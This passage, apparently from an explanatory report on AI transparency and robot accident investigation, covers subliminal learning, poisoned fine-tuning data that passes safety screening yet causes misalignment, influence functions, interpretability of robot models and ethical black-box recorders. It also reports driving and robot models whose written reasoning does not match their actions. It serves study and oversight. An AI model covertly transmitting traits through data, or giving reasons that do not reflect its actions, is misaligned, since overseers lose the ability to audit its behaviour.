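In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider the effect fragile. Most of the experiments with public models used LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. Tang and colleagues found it after full training, but in a far smaller model, so both results may be right. LoRA is a common method, and the finding gives little reassurance to companies that use it.

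None of these experiments involved a robot, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that earlier work had covered only language models. A robot maker could meet the main condition by training a new policy on the recorded actions of an older one with the same starting weights. It is unknown whether an unwanted habit would pass from the old policy to the new one.

### What reading the data can settle

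An examiner can read, search and count the contents of a dataset to establish what is in it, what is missing and what the label measures. Sometimes that is enough. If the footage for a pedestrian detector contains no children, a regulator can demand more footage without first proving that the detector misses them. A record of where the data came from also helps. For example, the public summaries that European Union law requires for some AI models might reveal that another model generated part of the data.

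But finding nothing wrong in training data doesn't establish that the data are harmless. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. A month later, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that harmful data that have little effect alone can have a larger effect when combined with other data. An examiner who approves each dataset separately may therefore miss the effect of combining them.

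Reading the training data can't prove the cause of a known fault either. In the health case, the label gave the researchers a good hypothesis, and they confirmed it by comparing three models that differed only in their labels. The subliminal learning experiments used the same kind of comparison, with two student models that differed only in which model had written their lists of numbers. The comparison revealed the preference even though nobody could identify the numbers responsible.

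Such a comparison finds only what the tester looks for, and only under the right conditions. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the training examples opened with an instruction that described the student as ChatGPT. When the test questions began with the same instruction, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned the teacher's favourite animal, the wolf. Without any opening instruction, only 13% did. When the instruction described the student as Qwen, another model, fewer than 1% did, so a tester who used that opening would have missed the preference.

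Access to a model's weights can reduce the guesswork about what it learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that uses the changes in a student model's weights to identify the trait it acquired, without the training data. The method requires the model the student started from, for comparison.

Retraining a large model is expensive, and a single run may not be conclusive because results vary with chance. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained with five random seeds for each trait. Nief and colleagues generated six datasets for most of their tests and found that the dataset affected the result more than randomness in training. An examiner with a specific suspicion can often start with a smaller model or part of the data, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with records from one hospital. If the smaller test shows the fault, she has a reason to ask for the full one.

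The choice of test also affects what a maker needs to keep. Reading the data requires only the examples and their labels, but retraining the system also requires the starting weights, settings and training code. If another model, called a teacher, generated the examples, its own training history may matter too. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining the data that trained it.

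## OpenVLA: a robot model with public demonstrations, code and weights

Few people outside a robot company could collect everything needed to retrain its system, but OpenVLA is an exception. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) released the model's weights and training code, and they trained it on robot recordings that anyone can download. If people still can't explain something OpenVLA does, secrecy is not the main reason.

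OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces a robot arm's next movement. It is end-to-end, so it has none of the readable stages that let investigators trace the Tempe car's mistakes. It has about seven billion weights, and across 29 tasks it succeeded 16.5 percentage points more often than RT-2-X, a closed Google model with 55 billion.

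By late 2026, OpenVLA is a historical example. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) credits it with inspiring many later models, a large share of them built directly on it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that one successor, OpenVLA-OFT, completes 97.1% of the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. Researchers now often study Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, the two models that *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines. OpenVLA picks each movement from a fixed list. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the π models instead generate continuous movements with a separate component, the action expert.

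### From a picture to a movement

Suppose someone tells an arm running OpenVLA to put a bowl on a plate.

1. The software scales the camera image to 224 × 224 pixels. Two image networks, SigLIP and DINOv2, turn small patches of it into lists of numbers. SigLIP is better at capturing what things are, and DINOv2 at capturing where they are.
2. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the form that a language model uses for words.
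3. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, takes in the patches and the instruction and predicts seven tokens, one after another. Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes.
4. Each token stands for a whole number from 0 to 255. Three of the numbers move the hand, three turn it, and one opens or closes the gripper.
5. The software converts the numbers into physical distances and angles, the arm moves, and the cycle starts again with a new image. On a high-end consumer graphics card, this happens about six times a second.

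The scale from 0 to 255 comes from the training recordings. Kim and colleagues ignored the most extreme 1% of movements at each end and divided the remaining range into 256 equal bins. If sideways movements ranged from −2 to +2 cm, each bin would be about 0.16 mm wide, and the number 200 would mean a move of about 1.1 cm to one side. Llama 2 had only 100 spare tokens, so the researchers overwrote its 256 least-used tokens.

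A log of this process would contain an image, an instruction and seven numbers. If the gripper closed short of the bowl, nobody could tell from the log whether the network had estimated the bowl's position incorrectly or started closing the gripper too early.

### What remains undisclosed

The robot recordings come from Open X-Embodiment, which by 2024 held more than 70 datasets and over two million recordings. Kim and colleagues kept the 970,000 that showed a single arm handling objects and included at least one view from an outside camera. They gave more weight to datasets with varied tasks and scenes. They also tried making DROID, a varied dataset, 10% of the training mix, but the model remained poor at predicting the movements in it, so they dropped it for the last third of training. An auditor who had only a list of datasets would not know that DROID was dropped.

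The weights of Llama 2, SigLIP and DINOv2 are public, but their training data and code are not. Kim and colleagues think the data probably ran to trillions of tokens. The undisclosed data matters because training on robot recordings leaves much of the older network in place. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such training repurposes fewer than a quarter of the neurons in the layers studied. Many of the others still represent recognisable ideas from the earlier training on text and pictures. If OpenVLA mistakes a cup for a bowl, the reason may therefore lie in pictures that outsiders can't inspect.

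The 970,000 public recordings also leave out any data that users add when they adapt OpenVLA to a new robot. Adapting it takes only 10 to 150 extra recordings, according to the 2025 survey, and a warehouse that does this creates this final set of training data itself.

Newer open models have the first gap too. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) presents a robot model with published datasets and full code for both training stages, so that anyone can reproduce it "from scratch". But training starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, an already trained vision-language model, and the published datasets and code don't cover how that model was made.

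### Tracing a failure to demonstrations

The most direct way to find out whether a demonstration contributed to a failure is to retrain the model without it. For OpenVLA, each retraining would take 14 days on 64 GPUs, or about 21,500 GPU-hours, and testing every demonstration individually would require 970,000 retrainings.

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out an example without any retraining. For a training example *z* and a behaviour *f* that the investigator wants to explain, the influence is

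Ψ = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*)

Here *ℓ*(*z*) is the model's error on the example, and ∇*ℓ*(*z*) is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest. Training on the example moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. *H* describes how sharply the average error rises as the weights move, so its inverse accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain them. ∇*f* converts the shift in the weights into a change in behaviour. The influence is the rate at which the behaviour changes as the example counts for more in training. To estimate the effect of removing the example, the investigator divides by the number of examples and reverses the sign.

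A simple example is an arm that learns a single number, how far to reach, from four demonstrations of 10, 10, 10 and 14 cm. If training minimises half the squared error, the arm learns the average, 11 cm. Both *H* and ∇*f* equal 1, so the influence of a demonstration of *y* cm is *y* − 11, or 3 for the longest one. By the formula, removing that demonstration should shorten the reach by 3/4 cm, to 10.25 cm, but retraining without it gives 10 cm. The formula identifies the right demonstration but underestimates its effect, because it treats the removal as a very small change. With thousands of demonstrations, the error in this example would almost disappear. In neural networks, *H* is too large to calculate exactly, which adds further errors.

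A robot's failure usually involves many movements, so Agia and colleagues, who ran the bookshelf experiment, score each demonstration over whole trial runs:

*S* = (1/*m*) Σ *R*ⱼ*A*ⱼ

The sum covers *m* runs. *A*ⱼ is the demonstration's total influence on the actions the robot took in run *j*, adjusted for length, and *R*ⱼ is 1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed. Suppose a demonstration has an influence of 0.2 on a successful run and 0.6 and 0.4 on two failed runs. Its score is (0.2 − 0.6 − 0.4)/3, or about −0.27, which makes it a candidate for removal.

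In one of their experiments, an arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up and repositioned first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which the camera could not see. Sliding no longer worked, but the arm kept doing it and failed every time. Using 25 trial runs, the method traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations. After the researchers used the scores to choose the training data, the arm succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. The rival method from the bookshelf experiment couldn't be used because there were no successes to compare with the failures.

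Nothing was wrong with the sliding demonstrations when people recorded them. The method shows where the behaviour came from, but someone still has to find out that the bin has changed and decide who should have expected the change.

Looking at the demonstrations is a poor substitute for these calculations. In simulated tasks with quality labels, another method chose better-rated demonstrations, but robots trained on those chosen by Agia and colleagues' method performed as well or better. In one task, removing almost any demonstration, even one rated poor, made the robot perform worse.

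The scores also need many runs, which is a problem for someone investigating a single accident. The rankings stabilized after 25 to 50 runs in two simulated tasks and after 50 to 100 in a harder one. From one accident, the investigator could calculate which demonstrations made the arm's actions more likely, but would need more runs to tell whether those demonstrations usually do harm.

The original method also suited only small policies, with about 24 million weights. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, adapted it to π0, which has billions. By compressing the calculations, they cut the cost from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours for 50 simulated tasks with 2,500 demonstrations. They then tested it with real arms on six tasks, such as stacking bowls and wiping a board, with 25 trials each:

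| Demonstrations used for training | Successes in 150 trials |
|---|---|
| All | 90 (60.0%) |
| Two thirds, chosen by influence | 102 (68.0%) |
| Two thirds, chosen at random | 75 (50.0%) |
| Two thirds, chosen by expert quality ratings | 71 (47.3%) |

Chance could explain the gap between the first two rows, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between choosing demonstrations by influence and choosing them at random. So the scores contain information about which demonstrations matter.

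Both studies cover only the demonstrations for particular tasks, not the huge collection used to train a general model. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of demonstrations, scoring OpenVLA's 970,000 would take around 10,000 GPU-hours, about half as much as training it took, and its larger size would add to that. Someone would still have to watch the top-ranked recordings and work out what they have in common.

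### Steering a robot from the inside

Public weights also let researchers examine the network while it runs. Häon and colleagues studied neurons that each add a fixed pattern to the network's signals. They identified the words that each pattern made more likely, which for some neurons were words such as "slow" or "up". They then held groups of these neurons at a high value and watched what the robot did.

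In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved on average about 28% further with "fast" neurons switched on than with "slow" ones. The researchers also tested π0-FAST, a relative of π0, on a physical UR5 arm, with 10 runs for each setting. Switching on "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin closer to the table, and "slow" neurons led to the smallest movements. These changes were larger than those from adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction. But "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. The researchers suggest that the model may already have represented its normal movements as high and fast.

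In the speed experiment, the researchers calculated the next movement under each setting but let the arm carry out only the normal one, so that the comparison would be fair. They showed that "slow" neurons change the movements the network proposes, but did not test whether the arm would complete the task more slowly.

Grant and colleagues made a more drastic change. They recorded the signals in π0.5's action expert during one task, then pasted them into the network while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. In simulation, the robot followed the old task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 runs. They repeated the test on a physical UR10e arm with two tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking blocks:

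| Signals pasted into the network | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the other task | 26 of 26 runs | 18 of 26 runs |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, equally strong | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block or closed on empty air. The signals seem to represent a location rather than an object. Grant and colleagues think this explains why these models often fail when someone moves an object slightly. Without pasted signals, the arm did go to the moved object, so the network can update the position from the camera image. The experiment shows what the late signals contain, but it doesn't show that the robot normally ignores what it sees.

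Grant and colleagues also found that the scene often matters more than the instruction. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% of the tasks in which the objects made the goal obvious, but only 12% of those in which one scene allowed several goals. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. So when a robot disobeys an instruction, the reason may be that the instruction had little effect on its actions.

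Interpreting the signals during a failure is harder than changing them, because a single neuron usually helps represent many things at once. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the signals as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at any moment. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) named these features from a list of facts, such as "gripper near bowl" or "gripper closing next". They kept a name only if the fact was nearly always true when the feature was active, including in recordings they had not used to choose the name.

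This lets researchers investigate why the gripper closed short of the bowl. If "gripper closing next" was active and "gripper near bowl" was not, Ahmed and colleagues diagnose a decision to close too early rather than a mistake about the bowl's position. They also checked that some of the features affect what the robot does. For twelve of the fourteen movements they tried, holding OpenVLA's feature for that movement at a high value made the arm move in the named direction in 92% to 100% of steps, up from 25% or less.

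The method also raises an alarm when the features depart from their pattern in successful runs. For π0.5, a failed run got a higher alarm score than a successful one about 99% of the time. That was no better than using the raw signals, but the method produced half as many false alarms. It ran on a physical robot as well as in simulation.

Researchers still disagree about how far such features can be trusted. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which at most one feature in ten was general, and fewer than one in 200 in OpenVLA. The others responded only to a few memorised scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to averaging the signals from all parts of the image and instruction before analysing them. Grant and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they rebuilt π0.5's signals from averaged features, its success rate fell from 81% to 3%.

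A list of feature names written in advance can omit the feature that explains a robot's behavior. For the warehouse arm that stopped for orange vests, the list would need to include "vest in view", and researchers would add that only if they already suspected the vest.

### Robots that write down their reasons

Some newer models generate a sentence or two about the scene and the plan before the robot moves. Reading this text may not reveal why the robot did something, although it looks much easier than other ways of finding out. The movement may not match the text, which *Do What You Say* (2025) calls a faithfulness gap. Even when they match, something other than the written plan may have caused the movement.

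In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms, in simulation. About 81% of the texts it generated included a plan to grasp or release something. The gripper then moved as planned in 9.0% of these cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since the arm may still have been on its way to the object, but the opposite movements are harder to explain as harmless.

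They also replaced the model's text before it chose its movements, using the same 100 runs each time:

| Text given to the model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86 |
| Correct reasoning | 89 |
| Its own reasoning with the action reversed ("release" for "grasp") | 91 |
| Gibberish | 90 |
| None | 91 |

The test showed no sign that the robot needed the text, though with 100 runs it could have missed a difference of up to about 10 points. Replacing the text did change roughly a fifth of the gripper commands, but the changes were not clearly related to the new text's content.

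*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports what seems to be the opposite result for the same model. The researchers corrupted the instruction in tasks where the robot could find out what to do only from language. Giving the model the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. The two results are compatible if the model uses the written reasoning mainly when it lacks the information elsewhere, because in Karnik and colleagues' test it still had the original instruction.

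The written reasoning has more effect in Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model. In one scene, the model generated text saying it would accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When Karnik and colleagues substituted the correct reasoning, the car slowed towards a stop. They then used a second model to correct the reasoning during driving. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the number with collisions fell from 46 to 32. Across all 888 drives, it fell from 144 to 136, which could be due to chance.

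*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for the same model, Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 both recognised the hazard in its text and responded accordingly in only 4.6% of cases, or about three scenes. In one scene, it wrote that it would yield to an inserted cyclist, then steered without slowing down. A model that the researchers had trained to be more consistent managed 7.6%, or about five scenes. None of the models had seen AI-edited images in training, so these low scores are weak evidence about ordinary driving.

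Foutter and colleagues also explain that consistency between a model's written reason and its movement would not show that the reason produced the movement, because the model could write a sensible reason and make the matching movement without using the text to calculate it. To rule this out, an examiner has to change the text and see whether the movement changes too. A robot's written reason is therefore a hypothesis for an accident investigator to test by replay, like a suspicion about a vest.

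### What other makers publish

Makers of other robot models have released less than OpenVLA's makers did. *VLATest* (2024) notes that Google released its RT-1 model but not the 130,000 demonstrations behind it. Outsiders can test and inspect RT-1, but they can't trace a failure to a particular demonstration. Google kept the later RT-2-X closed, and Kim and colleagues complained that outsiders could see little of such models' design, training or mix of data.

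Outsiders can run Nvidia's GR00T N1, which came with totals for its training data. The 2025 survey lists 3,300 hours of real robot data, 1,700 hours of synthetic data and 2,500 hours of video of people. An auditor can work out from these figures that less than half of the training material showed a real robot, but not whether any of it showed a bowl near the edge of a table.

Outsiders can replay OpenVLA's decisions, but the public files contain no record of how people's robots have behaved in use. Waymo's disclosures in 2026 let outsiders calculate how often its cars crash, but not replay the cars' decisions.

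### Explaining one failed grasp

Suppose a robot arm in a hospital kitchen runs a version of OpenVLA that the hospital has fine-tuned. The gripper closes short of a bowl and knocks it onto a worker's foot. Even if the hospital also publishes its own recordings and weights, some of the worker's questions will be harder to answer than others.

| Question | Can an investigator answer it today? |
|---|---|
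| Would the model do this again with the same image? | Yes, by replaying it |
| What in the image made the difference? | Often, by editing the image and replaying it |
| Which of the hospital's recordings led to it? | Roughly, with influence functions |
| Did the model misjudge the bowl's position or close too early? | Sometimes, if researchers have found and tested features for both |
| How did the model get from the pixels to that mistake? | No |
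| Did something in Llama 2's training contribute? | No, because the data are not public |
| Did this arm run this version on that image? | Only with a reliable log |

The fifth question would remain open even if Meta published everything about Llama 2. Researchers can use features to show that the model represented the gripper as about to close, but they can't yet follow the whole calculation that produced this state, and the worker may not need them to. If moving the bowl 5 cm in the image makes the arm grasp correctly, and the hospital's recordings all show bowls in one place, she has a good explanation and the hospital knows to record bowls in other places.

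The last question matters more to her, because every other answer depends on it. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that transparency for robots has to cover decisions made in real time from sensor readings, and published files can't supply those readings. Newer models also need a more detailed log than OpenVLA. The π models start each movement from random noise, so the same image can lead to different movements. Grant and colleagues reused the original noise when they replayed signals on their physical arm. To reproduce an accident exactly, an investigator would need the robot to have saved that noise.

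## The ethical black box: a flight recorder for robots

Large aircraft have carried data recorders since 1958, so that investigators can find out what a plane was doing before it crashed. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed a similar recorder, the ethical black box, for robots and other autonomous systems. It would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal states. ("Black box" here means a recorder and is unrelated to black-box access.) They argue that investigators need these records to establish how and why a robot caused an accident and who was responsible, and that without them the public is unlikely to trust robots. They call the box "ethical" because they think it would be wrong to let robots work among people without one.

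### The argument from aviation

A flight recorder is useful because independent investigators read it. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, describe how this works in aviation. National agencies, the first of which dates from 1915, combine the recorder's data with interviews and company documents to work out what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. Airlines also investigate failures that hurt nobody, and the industry shares what it learns on the principle that "anybody's accident is everybody's accident". Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, accept that a recorder does little for safety without such investigations.

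Sharing findings makes at least as much sense for robots, since many of them run the same software. But robot accidents mostly have no independent investigators. The NTSB can investigate accidents involving driverless cars, but in 2020 Winfield and colleagues knew of no equivalent for robots in homes, shops and care homes, and they doubted that Britain's care and workplace regulators had the expertise to investigate. Even the number of accidents is uncertain. A search of one American government database found 29 deaths involving robots since 1984, while another agency counted 61 between 1992 and 2015.

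The proposal also conflicts with the aviation model over blame. Aviation keeps safety investigations separate from lawsuits and discipline so that people will speak openly. European rules, for example, prevent anyone from using information collected in a major air accident investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Winfield and Jirotka, however, want their recorder to help establish responsibility. If robot makers copied aviation exactly, the visitor whom the warehouse arm struck might be unable to use its log to claim compensation. One compromise would protect what people tell investigators but let a court see the log.

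Robots also vary much more than airliners do. Winfield and colleagues expect driverless cars, healthcare robots and toys to need separate standards.

### What the draft standard would record

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of a standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. The recorder stores plain text in three kinds of record. One record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person. Another gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest hold data from the robot: motor commands and positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound clips, users' commands and the robot's decisions. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot.

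The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and commands whenever they occur. For the warehouse arm that stopped only for orange vests, a shortened record from the moment of the accident might look like this:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RD | Robot data record |
| ebbD 2026:03:12 | Date |
| ebbT 14:07:32:000 | Time on the recorder's clock |
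| botT 14:07:31:900 | Time on the robot's clock |
| actD 001:+0045.00 | Position commanded for motor 1 |
| actV 001:+0044.20 | Actual position of motor 1 |
| camF 01:00307200:… | Image from camera 1, 307,200 bytes long |
| decC 0002:no person detected | Decision 2 ("carry on") and the reason |
| sysX 01:policy 3.2 | Field for the maker's own use, here the software version |
| chkS 5B0E91D7 | Checksum |

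The draft lets the maker leave the reason blank. Every field for sensors, motors and decisions is optional, so a recorder could comply while storing little more than the time.

The suggested intervals are also too long for many accidents. The visitor was in plain view for two seconds, so a camera that saves an image every ten seconds would have had a one-in-five chance of recording her. In Tempe, 5.6 seconds passed between the first radar detection and the impact, enough for two or three records at two-second intervals. Those records would have missed most of the label changes that explained the crash. Makers can record more often, but a standard for fast or powerful robots would have to require it.

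The checksum, a short code calculated from the record, reveals accidental damage. Someone could still alter the record and calculate a new checksum, so protecting against tampering requires other methods. Winfield (2022), in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, calls the draft incomplete and invites corrections.

### Transparency levels for five audiences

A recorder mainly serves investigators. The IEEE transparency standard, which IEEE (2021) has since published in final form as IEEE 7001-2021, scores a system from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of its five audiences. Each level describes a property that an assessor either finds in the system or does not. A robot can therefore score well for its users and badly for investigators. Winfield and colleagues give examples of what each audience might need:

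| Audience | Less demanding | More demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The robot can explain what it just did | It can answer "What would you do if I fell down?" |
| Wider public | The robot identifies itself as a machine | It also warns people about the data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | Documents showing how the maker tested it | Source code, test materials and details of the training data |
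| Accident investigators | A log of inputs, commands and motor outputs | A log that also holds decisions and the reasons for them |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Evidence of the maker's quality management | Evidence that the maker assessed ethical risks |

The drafters based level 1 on what well-designed systems already offered or could easily offer. Some of the higher levels depended on research that was still under way. The drafters acknowledged that it may be very hard to design transparency into neural networks and systems that keep learning in use. A company can use the scales to assess a finished robot or to set requirements before building one.

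### Staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka developed their recorder in the RoboTIPS project, which tested it by staging accidents. Volunteers played the victim and the witnesses, mostly without knowing what was about to happen. Investigators who had not seen the accident then inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and read the log.

In the first scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly woman called Rose on her kitchen floor. Her care robot is wandering about and has not called for help. Winfield and colleagues invented the evidence for this case in 2020 to show how an investigation might go. Rose remembers slipping off a chair but not where the robot was, and the neighbour hadn't noticed it. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the flat's sensors, that its own sensors were giving faulty readings, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. But the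 log does not show why the readings were faulty. The likely cause is disinfectant, which the cleaner says she uses to wipe the robot every week.

The team staged the accident with a humanoid robot called Pepper in April 2022, and again that July. Five volunteers took part each time, and both pairs of investigators correctly worked out the robot's role. Winfield describes the witnesses in the first run as "not always reliable", but he withheld the detailed findings to avoid spoiling the second. RoboTIPS's short notice about the July run doesn't describe what the log corrected either.

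In June 2023, the project staged an investigation of a scenario with no accident, in which a girl's attachment to a robot dog had become a source of stress. The investigators used testimony and the log to find out why the dog was misbehaving. The scenario included a software virus that changed the dog's behaviour.

The fullest account is Winfield, Webb and colleagues' *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024). An exoskeleton is a motorised suit that helps its wearer lift things. In the simulation, a warehouse worker called Paul wears one on his arms to put boxes on high shelves. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work against his manager's advice, without waiting for another supervisor, and a box falls on his face. A colleague finds him unconscious.

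Volunteers acted this out in February 2024. The recorder was supposed to store twelve values a second: six for the muscle signals in Paul's arms and the commands based on them, and six for the position, torque and temperature of the suit's elbows. The muscle readings were missing because of an unplanned fault on the day. Two investigators interviewed Paul, Mike, the second supervisor, the manager, a paramedic and a representative of the manufacturer.

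| Question | Witnesses | Recorder | Investigators' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said Paul used the suit's strength to push him; Paul denied it | No arm movement at the time; muscle readings missing | Perhaps not, with low confidence |
| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Paul said the suit stopped responding; the manager thought he was upset and may have moved wrongly | All values fell to zero | The suit lost power, with high confidence |

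The recorder's data supported Paul's account of the second accident over his manager's theory. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power failure. But they also report that a row of zeros could mean that the recorder itself had failed. They recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is switched on and working. The paramedic also had difficulty moving Paul's arm because the suit had gone stiff, which is further evidence that the suit had failed.

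The investigators did not resolve whether Paul pushed Mike. Even with the muscle readings, a log with one record a second might miss a quick shove. They found the muscle and control data hard to understand, and wanted an exoskeleton expert and a tool for playing back the log. They thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

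These studies are very small, with two investigators per run in the care-robot and exoskeleton investigations. No team worked without the log for comparison, so nobody can say how much the log improved the investigators' conclusions. The researchers also wrote the scenarios, and in the exoskeleton case they cut the power themselves. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) had planned to keep project researchers off the team investigating the care-robot accident. Carl Macrae, a co-author of that plan, later led the exoskeleton investigation, although nobody had briefed him on the scenario. It would be more convincing to give the same accident to many outside teams and withhold the log from half of them.

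### Replay with one input changed

If the warehouse arm runs an end-to-end model, its recorder can store every image and motor command and still contain no reason for any of the commands. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a robot with a separate module for ethical reasoning, and suggests that recorded internal states would let an investigator discover "exactly why" the robot made a wrong decision. The recorder would store the steps of that module's reasoning. An end-to-end model has no such steps, and if another model wrote a sentence for the "reason" field, that sentence might have little to do with what moved the arm.

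Investigators can instead look for the reason by replaying edited images, as in the warehouse inquiry, if the maker has kept the exact software version. They also need its original settings and any random noise the robot saved, and they have to start the replay early enough in the recording to restore anything the policy had stored from earlier frames. Even then, the commands may differ very slightly from the originals if the replay runs on a different chip.

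Keeping old versions takes little storage. OpenVLA, for example, has seven billion weights and takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per weight. The maker needs only one copy of each version, however many robots run it, and each robot's log needs only a reliable identifier for the version.

If the robot did not save its random noise, investigators can't reproduce the exact decision, but they can run each case many times. Suppose the arm carries on in 97 of 100 replays of the original images, and in 4 of 100 with an orange vest painted onto the visitor. This would show that the vest makes a large difference. Investigators should also try an equally bright vest in another colour. If the arm stops for that too, it may be responding to brightness or contrast instead of orange.

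Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the arm fails to stop whenever a person has no vest, and also whenever sunlight glares on the lens, and that both were true when it hit the visitor:

| | Glare in the image | Glare removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grey coat | Carries on | Carries on |
| Orange vest painted on | Carries on | Stops |

Removing the glare alone changes nothing, and neither does adding the vest alone. An investigator who made only those two tests might conclude that neither the glare nor the missing vest mattered. The same problem arises with Rose's accident. Winfield and colleagues propose testing each suspected cause by asking whether the accident would still have happened without it. The robot's damaged sensors were a real fault, but repairing them alone would have made no difference. Even if the robot had heard Rose or detected her fall, it could not have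 raised the alarm, because its connection had failed.

Replay shows only how a particular version responds to particular images. It can't prove that the robot ran that version or that the images are genuine, and it doesn't explain how the network came to rely on vests.

### TRACE: recording reasons as the robot decides

Instead of searching for reasons afterwards, a maker can build a robot that records them as it makes each decision. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, presents a design of this kind called TRACE. In one simulated test, a warehouse robot detected a worker 1.5 metres away and stopped. The decision went through four layers:

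1. **Semantic perception** identified a cluster of lidar points as a pedestrian. This layer stores each object's position, the system's confidence in the label, and the sensor data that supports it.
2. **Belief reasoning** estimates things that the sensors can't measure directly, and links each estimate to its evidence. Here the collision risk was 0.70.
3. **Action synthesis** chose to stop. It also recorded that the robot would have slowed down if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.
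4. **Execution verification** compares what the robot did with what it had planned and saves a time-stamped record.

Temel scored these records on three measures, using 500 simulated decisions in five situations, such as an empty route or an approaching forklift:

| Measure | Definition | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence traceability | Share of the factors in a decision that the record links to a sensor reading | 98.6% |
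| Temporal continuity | Share of the time period without gaps in the record | 99.0% |
| Decision reconstructability | Share of decisions with the action, the alternatives and the reason all on record | 98.1% |

The last result is doubtful, because the paper also states that 23 of the 500 records were incomplete, which would make the result 95.4%. This lower figure fits the simulation's settings better. Temel programmed the simulation to cut off the reason in 2% of cases and to fail to generate the alternative conditions in 2.5%. These faults together would leave about 22 of 500 records incomplete. The score therefore largely reflects failure rates that Temel chose, and real hardware might fail more or less often.

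Temel also compares TRACE with LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. TRACE scores far higher, but Temel estimated the other methods' scores from their design rather than by running them. Temel acknowledges that no one tested whether investigators find TRACE's records useful.

A high score also doesn't mean the reason is good. If the vest-detecting arm used TRACE, its record could link "no person detected" to the camera image, list "stop" as an alternative and give "path clear" as the reason for carrying on. The record would score 100% for traceability and reconstructability without showing that the detector was responding to vests. But it would point investigators to the perception layer, where they could start a replay.

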